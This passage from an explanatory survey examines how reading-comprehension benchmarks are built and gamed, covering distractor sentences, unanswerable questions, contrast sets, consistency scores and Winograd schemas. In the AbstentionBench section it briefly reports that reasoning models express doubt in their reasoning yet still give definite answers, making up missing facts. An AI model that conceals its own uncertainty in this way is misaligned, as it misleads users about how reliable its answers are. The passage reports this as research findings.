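4. If it doesn't, ask the model for the missing fact alone. In another of Yun and colleagues' examples, a model had to name the county where Mark Dismore was born. It saw only a paragraph about Greenfield, in Hancock County, and answered "Hancock County". It couldn't say where Dismore was born, so it had almost certainly skipped that step.
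5. If the model does know the fact, repeat the deletion with invented names in both the text and the question. Memory can't help now, so a model that keeps succeeding is probably skipping the step.

An evaluator should repeat this over many questions, because a single answer may be a lucky guess. The fourth step can also mislead, because a model may be unable to state a fact that still influences its answer.

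Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the intermediate step directly. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of such work, a model that reasons through the steps forms an internal representation of the bridge entity, such as Thom Yorke in the Radiohead question. A model that takes a shortcut may link the first entity directly to the answer.

Another option is to grade each step of a model's written reasoning. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-step questions with an approved answer for every step, and reports that models make more errors on the later steps. Grading the steps helps locate mistakes, but it is weaker evidence of how a model reached a correct answer. A model that picked the only currency in the text could still write plausible reasoning that includes Belfast as an intermediate step.

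## Changing the text and watching the answer

The tests described so far mostly show how a benchmark can be solved. A researcher can also edit the text given to a system that already answers well and check whether its answers change when they should.

Some edits don't change the right answer. If the story of Jack's silent piggy bank also mentions that his sister's money box rattled loudly, there is still no money in Jack's. Other edits do change the answer, such as making Jack's piggy bank rattle when he shakes it, which means he has some money.

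A good test includes both kinds of edit, because a system can pass either one for a bad reason. A system that ignores the passage and answers from memory will never be misled by the sister's money box, and one that switches between "yes" and "no" whenever the wording changes will do well on edits that reverse the answer.

### A distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of SQuAD passages without changing the questions or answers. Their main method builds the sentence in four steps. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

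1. *Change the question.* A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. *Choose a fake answer.* The program has a stock answer for each of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. *Combine them into a statement.* The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
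4. *Have people check it.* Five crowd workers correct the grammar, and three others reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

The method then tries each approved version on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

In another example, the passage says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one of the better systems of the time answered Elway correctly from the original passage but switched to Jeff Dean when the sentence was added.

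The average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4% when Jia and Liang added a sentence to each passage. In the four systems they examined closely, the new answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong.

Counting only the most damaging of several added sentences overstates how much a typical distraction lowers scores. When the researchers added one approved sentence at random, the 16 systems averaged 46.6%. People scored 92.6% on the original passages and 89.2% with a random distractor. Their score fell to 79.5% under the worst-case rule, mostly because at least one of several groups of people will usually make a mistake. Only 27.3% of the people's new errors came from the added sentence.

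Even the systems' successes looked like word matching. The system that answered "Jeff Dean" was more likely to answer correctly despite a distractor if the original passage repeated part of the question word for word. The question and the original passage shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the cases where it answered correctly and 21.0% of those where it didn't.

Jia and Liang also trained one system on passages with distractor sentences, which raised its score on such passages from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used different stock answers, the score dropped to 39.2%. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid answers like "Jeff Dean".

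Later models do much better on the original distractors. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports that, with a random distractor, a small version of BERT scores 74.3% and a large version of DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, scores 89.1%. The DeBERTa score is almost the same as the human score from 2017.

More elaborate distractors still lowered the scores of stronger models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) added whole paragraphs that formed a believable path to a wrong answer, similar to the false chains Tao and colleagues later used. On 250 multi-step questions, GPT-4's F1 score fell by 7 points with two such paragraphs and by 14 points with four.

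Wu and colleagues found that ordinary Wikipedia revisions, which aren't designed to mislead, also lowered models' accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

### Questions that the passage does not answer

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its passage, so a system can pick the words that seem most related to the question without checking that the passage supports them. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) considered this a root cause of the problem with distractors. For SQuAD 2.0, they had crowd workers write 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer.

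The workers saw each paragraph along with its existing, answerable questions. Their own questions had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph about American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't give the name, but a system that doesn't check for this may answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

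Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of these questions by hand:

| Why the passage does not answer the question | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| A different name, number or date | 21 |
| A word with the opposite meaning | 20 |
| A condition that rules out the tempting answer | 15 |
| An added or removed negation | 9 |
| A condition that nothing in the passage meets | 4 |
| Other missing information | 24 |
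| The passage does answer it (a mistake) | 7 |

So half of the questions (the first, second and fourth rows) differ from the passage by a small change in wording, such as "fourth assessment report" instead of the third.

The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 85.8% on the old SQuAD and 66.3% on the new one. People scored 89.5%, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9%. The tempting answers worked as intended, since about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched them exactly. They hoped the test would lead to models that "understand language at a deeper level".

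Scores rose quickly. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), a BERT-based system reached 83% in 2019, and by 2021 the leading system outscored people. But the skill didn't carry over well to other questions. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites research in which models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did poorly on text from other sources. Models also still struggled with unanswerable questions from people who wanted to know something and weren't trying to trick a system. *AGent* (2023) reports that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 also struggled with unanswerable questions that a program had generated.

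These results count against the claim about deep understanding. A system that had learned to check whether a passage supports an answer should manage it no matter who wrote the question. The models had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise the kinds of questions that SQuAD's workers wrote.

Language models have a related problem with declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from.

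Some of the questions were mathematics problems with everything deleted except the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, but still finished with a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem can be solved, but don't say so when it can't.

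So a model that fails to abstain may still have detected that something was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for giving definite answers. They also found that models abstained more often when a prompt described when they should. They don't think such a prompt fixes the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But a prompt can only help a model abstain on the right questions if the model can already distinguish some of them from answerable ones. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

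### Contrast sets

SQuAD 2.0's workers changed what the question asked for. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more general method, in which experts make small edits to the passage or the question, usually so that the right answer changes. The edited versions of one item form a *contrast set*. Because the edits are small, most accidental cues remain but now point to the wrong answer.

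The experts write their edits without checking how any model responds. This is the main difference from Jia and Liang's worst-case distractors, and it keeps the test from being tailored to one system's weaknesses.

Many questions in DROP, the test that involves arithmetic, ask which of two events happened first, and the passage usually mentions the events in the order they happened. A system can therefore do well by choosing the event mentioned first. To prevent this, the editors changed the order of the events in the question or the passage, or changed the dates.

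In one DROP passage, the Spanish regain the city of Breda in the spring of 1625 and repulse an attack in the autumn. Suppose the question is which happened first. If an editor moves the attack to the previous winter but leaves the sentences in the same order, the right answer changes from the recapture of Breda to the attack. A system that goes by the order of the sentences will still answer the recapture.

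Gardner and colleagues edited items from ten datasets. These are the results for four reading tests:

| Test | Original items (%) | Edited items (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (keeping track of who is who) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |

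*Consistency* is the percentage of sets in which the system answers every version correctly, including the original. It isn't comparable between tests, because larger sets give a system more chances to fail. BoolQ has nearly five edited versions per set and DROP has about one and a half.

The researchers also compared the system's scores on 100 of the DROP edits by type. Its F1 was 67.5% when the edit added a step of reasoning, 53.2% when it reversed part of the question (from "shortest" to "longest", for example), and 47.3% when it changed the order of events. If the edits only made the questions harder, the extra steps should have lowered the score most. The low score on reordered events is consistent with a system that had relied on the order of the text.

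Passing a contrast set proves less than failing one. Gardner and colleagues note that editors can't write every possible version of an item, so a system that answers all the written versions correctly may still fail on another.

### How high accuracy can hide low consistency

Consistency depends on where a system's errors fall as well as how many it makes. Suppose a test has ten sets of four questions, and a system gets 36 of the 40 questions right, for an accuracy of 90%. If its four errors are all in one set, it has nine perfect sets and its consistency is 90%. If they are in four different sets, it has only six perfect sets and its consistency is 60%.

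In general, with accuracy a and k questions per set, consistency lies between

max(0, 1 − k(1 − a)) and a.

If the errors are independent of each other, consistency will be about aᵏ, which is 66% in this example.

A shortcut can produce a much larger gap. Suppose each set has two versions of a question about which event came first. In the original, the passage describes the events in order, and in the edited version it describes them in reverse. A system that always picks the event mentioned first gets 100% on the original questions, and would seem to have mastered the task if those were the only ones tested. But it gets every edited question wrong, so its consistency is zero. Flipping a coin for each question would give a consistency of 25%.

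Low consistency can come from scattered slips or from a single bad rule. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at which versions the system gets wrong. A system that follows a bad rule will fail mainly on the edits that reverse the cue the rule depends on.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in 18 recent models. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants may change the names, the order of the clauses, the picture or the right answer, but they require the same skill. The questions are meant to be easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam.

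Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a family, drawn from those six, would all be correct. If cⱼ is the number of right answers to question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n, the score for a family is

∏ⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4).

Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. It has given 23 right answers out of 24, so its accuracy is 96%. But its score for the family is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

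The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on families, the stricter measure. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on families. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not in the top five, scored 91.2% and 63.0%. About four points of that gap come from a few families in which the model refused to answer, which counts as an error.

GPT-6.2 Astra kept failing on the same few questions. If its errors had been random, with an independent 2.2% chance of failing on each try, it would have gotten 16 tries in a row right only about 70% of the time, and it did much better than that. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

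Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. But different models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, while there were few errors on the other three questions. Something about that variant must have made it harder for the models. We can't tell from the study whether people would also have found it hard, because they answered only the original question in each family.

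Those people got 90.8% of the original questions right without calculators or other tools. If their errors were independent, they would get four such questions in a row right about 68% of the time. Nobody has measured how people do across repeated tries and variants, so the models' 85.8% may well be higher than most people would score.

Most of the wrong answers on the test also had little to do with reading, since 73% came from mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects. On the families that use only text, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Another 8% of the wrong answers are more relevant to reading tests. In these, a model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. These shares are approximate because another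 AI model classified the errors.

The error rates may not be typical of easy questions, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed on it.

### Finding out what went wrong

A system that gives a wrong answer after an edit may have misread the text. But the edit may also have changed more than intended, or the question may have been bad from the start.

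All of these happen. Jia and Liang checked 100 of their successful distractors by hand and found one that conflicted with the right answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Kelly and colleagues removed the families that people found hard, which left 251. A further audit removed 115 of these for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key, or variants that changed the task.

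Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for bad questions in 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They found problems with up to 30% of the questions they sampled from SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, often because the answer key didn't list all the acceptable answers. One of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker made it by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question. A system's reply to this question is no evidence of how well the system reads.

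The true number of bad questions may be higher, because the method misses any question where all the models agree with a faulty answer key. Still, some of the models' errors were real. For example, one question asked "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" Gemini 1.5 Pro understood from the passage that the blockade came before the treaty, but then gave the wrong answer, the blockade. It and two other models got more than 85% of similar questions wrong.

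To separate bad edits from bad reading, researchers can give the original and edited versions to people who had no part in writing them. If people do equally well on both and the system doesn't, the system is probably at fault. If people's scores fall as well, the edited items are harder or less clear, and the researchers should take this into account when judging the system:

| Test | Fall in systems' scores (points) | Fall in people's scores (points) |
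|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with one random distractor | 28.8 | 3.4 |
| ROPES contrast sets | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Quoref contrast sets | 15.1 | 6.8 |

The result for distractors is convincing, because an edit that barely affected people lowered the systems' scores by more than a third. On Quoref, nearly half of the fall may be because the edited items are harder. Gardner and colleagues didn't report human scores for DROP, where their system's score fell the most.

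Averages can still hide bad items, so it helps to have several people answer each item and to check any on which most of them disagree with the answer key. People's answers can show that a question is clear and that its key is right, but not how hard the question should be for a model. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to make the fewest mistakes in the categories where people made the most.

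## Benchmarks built to require outside knowledge

One way to keep systems from passing a reading test by matching words is to ask about things the passage leaves out. For example, matching words is little help in answering whether Jack's piggy bank had any money in it if the passage doesn't say. Researchers have been building such tests since about 2010. They found it fairly easy to write questions that word matching can't answer, but much harder to write questions that require both the passage and outside knowledge.

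### One changed word

The best-known attempt uses very short texts. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give the example "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The system has to say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this is called a *Winograd schema*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the first one in 1972.

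Each sentence mentions two people or things and contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. Swapping one "special" word for another produces a second sentence in which the pronoun refers to the other person or thing. A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random.

Levesque and colleagues argue that shallow tricks don't work on this format. A program that always picks the thing mentioned first will answer "the trophy" to both versions and be right about one of them. A program that relies on any other clue the two sentences share will also average 50%. Only a clue that involves the special word can help, and they thought that statistics about that word rarely would, because words like "given" and "received" occur in much the same contexts. They called such questions "Google-proof", on the assumption that the answers weren't already on the web.

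The first half of the argument is a proof, but the second half depends on how well people write the schemas. Levesque and colleagues warn against a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a system can work out what "they" means without the rest of the sentence. They also reject a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Fast" is already associated with racecars, so a delivery truck works better.

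A schema can also be too ambiguous. In the sentence "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner," "he" could refer to either man.

These requirements make schemas slow to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The standard collection has only 273 sentences.

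### MCScript and its three pilots

*MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to longer texts. It focuses on *script knowledge*, which is knowledge of how everyday activities usually go. If a waitress brings Rachel's order and "she" eats the food, readers know that "she" is Rachel because customers eat the food that waitresses serve.

They tried three ways of collecting questions that would need such knowledge:

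1. *With the story in view.* Too many of the questions and answers stayed close to the story's wording.
2. *With questions borrowed from another story about the same activity.* More of the questions needed inference, but most made no sense with the new story, because they asked about details of the old one.
3. *With no story at all.* The writers were told only the activity, such as eating in a restaurant. Their questions fitted many stories, and a story didn't have to state the answer.

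Ostermann and colleagues chose the third method. They used about 20 stories for each of 110 activities, written "as if explaining it to a child". For each activity, ten people who hadn't seen the stories wrote 15 questions each. The researchers then randomly assigned 15 of these questions to each story.

Five people judged whether the story in each match gave the answer, whether a reader could infer it from common sense, whether nobody could know it, or whether the question didn't fit the story. At least three had to agree. Nearly half of the questions they agreed on were unanswerable. For the others, the judges wrote right and wrong answers, and the researchers generally kept the right answer that shared the fewest words with the story. Picking the answer that shared the most words with the story therefore scored only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

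The finished test has 13,939 questions, and 27.4% of them need common sense. The rest can be answered directly from the stories, even though the question writers had no story to copy from.

### Questions that don't need the story

In one MCScript story, someone buys an oak and plants it in the garden. The question is whether the hole was dug with a shovel or with bare hands. The story doesn't mention digging, so the answer has to come from common sense. But a reader who has never seen the story would also choose the shovel. Another question, whether a shower took a few minutes or a few hours, can also be answered without the story.

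The results suggest this was a common problem. A neural network built for reading tests scored 75.2% on the commonsense questions and 70.9% on those answered in the story. Ostermann and colleagues think the network had memorised the typical answers for each activity.

Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE at SemEval-2018 Task 11*, measured how accurately networks could answer questions when trained without the stories. A network given only the two answer options got 71.9% right, and adding the question raised this only to 73.2%. Their complete system, which also had the story, scored 85.1% on the same questions. Accuracy without the story was therefore about 66% as far above the 50% expected from guessing as the complete system's. This share may understate what can be answered without the story, since the complete system combined three models and the network without the story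 was a single simple one.

The complete system came second in a contest based on MCScript, even though it had no reasoning component or database of everyday facts. Ostermann, Roth and colleagues (2018) report in *SemEval-2018 Task 11* that the winner scored 83.95% on the contest's test questions and people scored 98.2%.

Questions that can be answered with common sense alone don't test reading, and neither do questions that can be answered by matching words. Of the four kinds of question in the earlier table, MCScript's writers aimed for the kind that needs both the passage and outside knowledge, but they often produced the kind that needs only outside knowledge.

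One way to check such a question is to ask whether a different story about the same activity could make the other answer right. If Jack's piggy bank had rattled, there would have been money in it, so that question passes. But hardly any ordinary story about planting a tree would make "bare hands" the better answer.

### Hiding the sentence with the answer

The makers of MCScript acknowledged the problem a year later. Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019), in *MCScript2.0*, point out that "Where did they wash their hair?" has almost the same answer in every story. They changed the method:

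1. Pick out about every fourth sentence of a story.
2. Have people write questions about the things and events in those sentences.
3. Delete the sentences.
4. Have other people answer the questions from what is left.

They also replaced the wrong answers with ones that a simple classifier found hard to tell from the right ones. The new test has 19,821 questions, half of which need common sense. They compared the two tests using TriAN, a neural network that can look up everyday facts in a database:

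| Test | Story gives the answer (%) | Common sense needed (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCScript | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| MCScript2.0 | 78 | 67 | 72 |

People still scored 97%. About two-thirds of the network's overall drop came from the new wrong answers and one-third from the new questions.

Deleting a sentence makes the story less likely to state the answer, but it doesn't make the rest of the story necessary for answering the question. One question in MCScript2.0 asks whether a cake went into the oven after mixing the batter or after eating the cake. Another asks when someone brought plates and cutlery to the table, and the wrong answer is "after placing them on the table". Nobody needs the story to answer either question. All three models in the comparison had the stories, so the lower scores show that the questions are harder, but not that they test reading better.

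People wrote the more than 9,000 multiple-choice questions in *CommonsenseQA* from a database of everyday facts. The passages came later, from a web search for each question, so the benchmark mainly tests knowledge. *ReCoRD* is built around its passages. A program removes a name from a news text, and the system has to work out the missing name. But the names are real, so a language model may have learned the answer in training, as with the Who-did-What questions.

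### How systems beat the Winograd schemas

Winograd schemas seem to avoid MCScript's problem, because changing one word of the text changes the answer. They were also very hard for several years. In the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% right in a preliminary round of ordinary pronoun questions, which weren't in pairs. The best score on the standard collection then rose suddenly, reaching 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, according to Kocijan and colleagues. People had scored about 92% on a large sample of the same schemas.

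The systems might have acquired the everyday knowledge the schemas were meant to require, or the special words might have contained statistical clues after all.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, looked for such clues. They judged that word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a map will show a building because "it" is very famous, and buildings are famous more often than maps are. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, got 91.9% of these right and 65.7% of the others, for an overall score of 69.2%. Leaving out the 37 sentences would have lowered its score by only 3.5 points, so obvious associations explain only a small part of its success.

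They also swapped the names in 131 sentences. If Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie although she sees that she is open, the first "she" is Emma. With the names swapped, it is Janie. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, and it changed its answer in only 63% of cases, when it should have done so every time. This shows that the particular names affected its choices. But a system that always changes its answer isn't necessarily reasoning either, because a program that always picks the first name would do the same and get about half the questions right.

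#### Scoring both sentences together

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a model credit only when it got both sentences of a pair right. A version of RoBERTa trained on similar sentences got 89.7% of single sentences right and 79.4% of pairs. The researchers take the gap as a sign that ordinary scoring had exaggerated progress.

Any model with that accuracy would show a gap of about this size if its errors were independent, because it would get 0.897², or about 80%, of the pairs right. The paper does not point out that each failed pair contained exactly one error, which follows from the model getting 28 sentences wrong and failing 28 of the 136 pairs. The two sentences of a pair have opposite answers, so in those 28 pairs the model must have given the same answer twice, regardless of the special word. In the other 108 pairs, it changed its answer correctly,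 which no trick that ignores the special word could do.

The model could still have been using the special word in a shallow way. To test this, Elazar and colleagues deleted the two candidates from the sentence. Given "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the model had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It got 40% of pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing. They expected people to find such sentences impossible, but didn't test any people. Many people could probably solve this one, because trophies go into suitcases and not the other way round. Some of the model's success on these fragments may therefore reflect the knowledge that the schemas were supposed to test.

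In a harsher version, the model saw only the clause with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". It got 34% of all pairs right, but exactly 25% when the researchers left out the sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had marked as associative. So this clue seems confined to the sentences people had already identified as flawed.

Memorization is another possible explanation. The trophy sentence has appeared in hundreds of articles about AI, and the model solved even the two damaged versions. Elazar and colleagues also note that GPT-3's training data included some of the Winograd questions. Levesque and colleagues had assumed the answers would not be on the web, but by then they were.

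Elazar and colleagues also tested six models that had not been trained on schemas, and concluded that they performed at random. This conclusion fits the results on WinoGrande, a larger set of schemas, better than the results on the original schemas, where the best model got 58% of pairs right. On WinoGrande, the models got 8% to 21% of pairs right, which is worse than the 25% expected from coin flips. They often gave the same answer to both sentences, which always fails the pair.

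#### What the defeat showed

In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever ways to solve the schemas "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, conclude that he was right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well. They also say the schemas covered too little of common sense. For example, only one involves reasoning about what one person knows about another's beliefs.

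Kocijan and colleagues argue more persuasively that the test is a poor measure of common sense than that the systems lack it. If a system can reach 90% after training on thousands of similar sentences, its score is weak evidence of general common sense, but it doesn't show that the system has none. To support the second claim, they cite other mistakes by the models of their time, such as GPT-3, and studies in which models that solved schemas often couldn't pick out the correct explanation. Those models are now several generations old.

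### WinoGrande and HellaSwag

WinoGrande was an attempt to fix the Winograd schemas by producing far more of them. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a program discarded those that simple classifiers could solve, which left 12,282. The program often removed only one sentence of a pair, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had lost their partner.

This undoes the best feature of the original design, in which pairing the sentences guaranteed that a fixed trick would fail half the time. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa scored 78.3% on all of WinoGrande's development questions and 71.5% on those that still had a partner, so it must have scored about 84% on the rest.

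Some of the sentences were also carelessly written. In one, a waiter can't cover the round tables with the square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. By the time Kocijan and colleagues wrote, the top system had reached 91.2%, close to the 94% that people scored.

Elazar and colleagues think better of WinoGrande because their model did worse on its fragments than on fragments of the original schemas. Filtering seems to have removed many simple clues. However, the model got both sentences wrong in about 44 of 284 pairs, which never happened on the original schemas. In those pairs, the special word changed the model's answer, but the answer was wrong both times. The filter may have favoured sentences where the obvious association is misleading, or the sentences may just be confusing.

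In SWAG, a system has to choose how a scene continues. People wrote the right endings, and a language model generated the wrong ones. Trichelair and colleagues found that BERT chose the right ending 80.9% of the time when given the scene and 70.0% of the time without it. Chance is 25%, so BERT retained about 80% of its above-chance accuracy without the scene.

SWAG's successor, HellaSwag, was meant to be harder, but the newer models in the *BenchMarker* study still solved 84% of its items without the scenes. Choosing the only plausible ending may well take some common sense, so HellaSwag could still be a fair test of that. But as a test of whether a system understands the given scene, it has the same fault as MCScript.

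### Conditions that nobody mentions

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Four chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five consistently answered correctly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that even a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash may say "drive" because it has inferred that the car has to be there, or because it always recommends driving. To tell the difference, they also ask about a trip that doesn't require the car, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understands both situations will say "drive" for the first and "walk" for the second.

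Their main test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. The two versions differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The background knowledge stays the same, so a model can only answer both correctly if it uses the text. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the option that the condition calls for (such as driving) when the condition applies, and p_R how often it chooses that option when the condition doesn't apply. Its *selectivity* is

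S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores the condition has a selectivity of 0, even if it always drives and therefore gets every ordinary car-wash question right. These are results for five of the ten models:

| Model | p_A (%) | p_R (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.82 |
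| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first of the ten models on the usual kind of test, which asks only about cases where the condition applies, but it ranked fourth on selectivity. All ten models applied a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that was present.

The two errors aren't equally serious. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, but driving there for a gift card still works and is wrong only in the sense that people prefer walking. Li and colleagues required at least four of five raters to agree on each answer, which helps, but they used the same ratings to choose the questions and to calculate the human score. This makes the human score higher than it would be on new questions.

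The models did worst when something, such as a car, had to be physically present. They chose the right option in 73% of those cases, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

#### Varying the distance

For seven models whose weights are public, Li and colleagues could measure how strongly each one leaned towards an answer. They calculated

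s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model fully grasped that the car had to be there, s would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as when the trip was to a coffee shop. The need for the car lowered the whole curve but didn't settle the answer. Six of the models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

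The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car-wash question right at every distance. But it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change its choice. If the test had included only the car-wash question, GPT-OSS-120B would have looked like the only model that understood.

This experiment made the models answer immediately, so it doesn't show what they would do after reasoning. On CORE-100, however, telling four models to think step by step changed their selectivity by about 0.01 at most. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in the main comparison produced a reliable improvement, and it was small.

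The grading method can also create errors. When Li and colleagues told a judge model which condition a question was about, the judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the condition didn't apply. A judge that was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply made no such mistakes.

The study tested commercial models as they were in July 2026, so its failure rates may not hold for later versions. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, from November, rarely got a simple question wrong on a single try. But that test wasn't built around unstated conditions, so it can't show whether newer models still apply such conditions where they don't belong.

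## How the way questions are written decides what models learn

SQuAD, MNLI and most other benchmarks of the 2010s came with a training set, which the same people wrote in the same way as the test questions. If those writers had a habit that gave answers away, a system could learn it in training and use it on the test. How the questions were written therefore affected what systems learned as well as what their scores meant. Researchers usually test large language models without this training, so only some of the findings apply to them.

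### Words that predict the answer

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) sets a strict standard for tests of language understanding, which is that no single feature of the text should carry information about the answer. It calls every such correlation an artifact, even one that comes from ordinary language use. For example, a film review containing the word "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but a competent reader knows that the word also appears in sarcastic and negative reviews, and reads the rest. A system that relies on the word has learned something about how reviewers write, but not how words combine to form meaning.

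To find such words, they use a standard statistical test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of questions that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a particular answer, and p₀ is the share expected if the word had no effect.

In an invented yes/no test, the two answers are equally common, so p₀ is 0.5. The word "ever" appears in 900 questions, and the answer to 540 of them is yes, so p̂ is 0.6 and z = 0.1/√(0.25/900) = 6. If "ever" appeared in only 100 questions and the answer to 60 of them was yes, z would be 2.

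A z-score of 2 would be weak evidence that a word is an artifact, because SNLI contains about 28,000 different words and some 600 harmless ones would score above 2 by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this, which raises the cutoff to about 5 at their chosen significance level. "Ever" therefore counts as an artifact only in the larger test.

They also model how such a lean arises. Suppose writers think of "yes" and "no" questions equally often, but discard a fraction r of the questions that contain "ever" and have the answer no. The share of "yes" answers among the remaining "ever" questions is then

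1 / (2 − r)

which is 0.6 when r is one third. Collecting more questions from the same writers leaves the share at 0.6 and only makes the lean easier to detect. A larger dataset is therefore no remedy.

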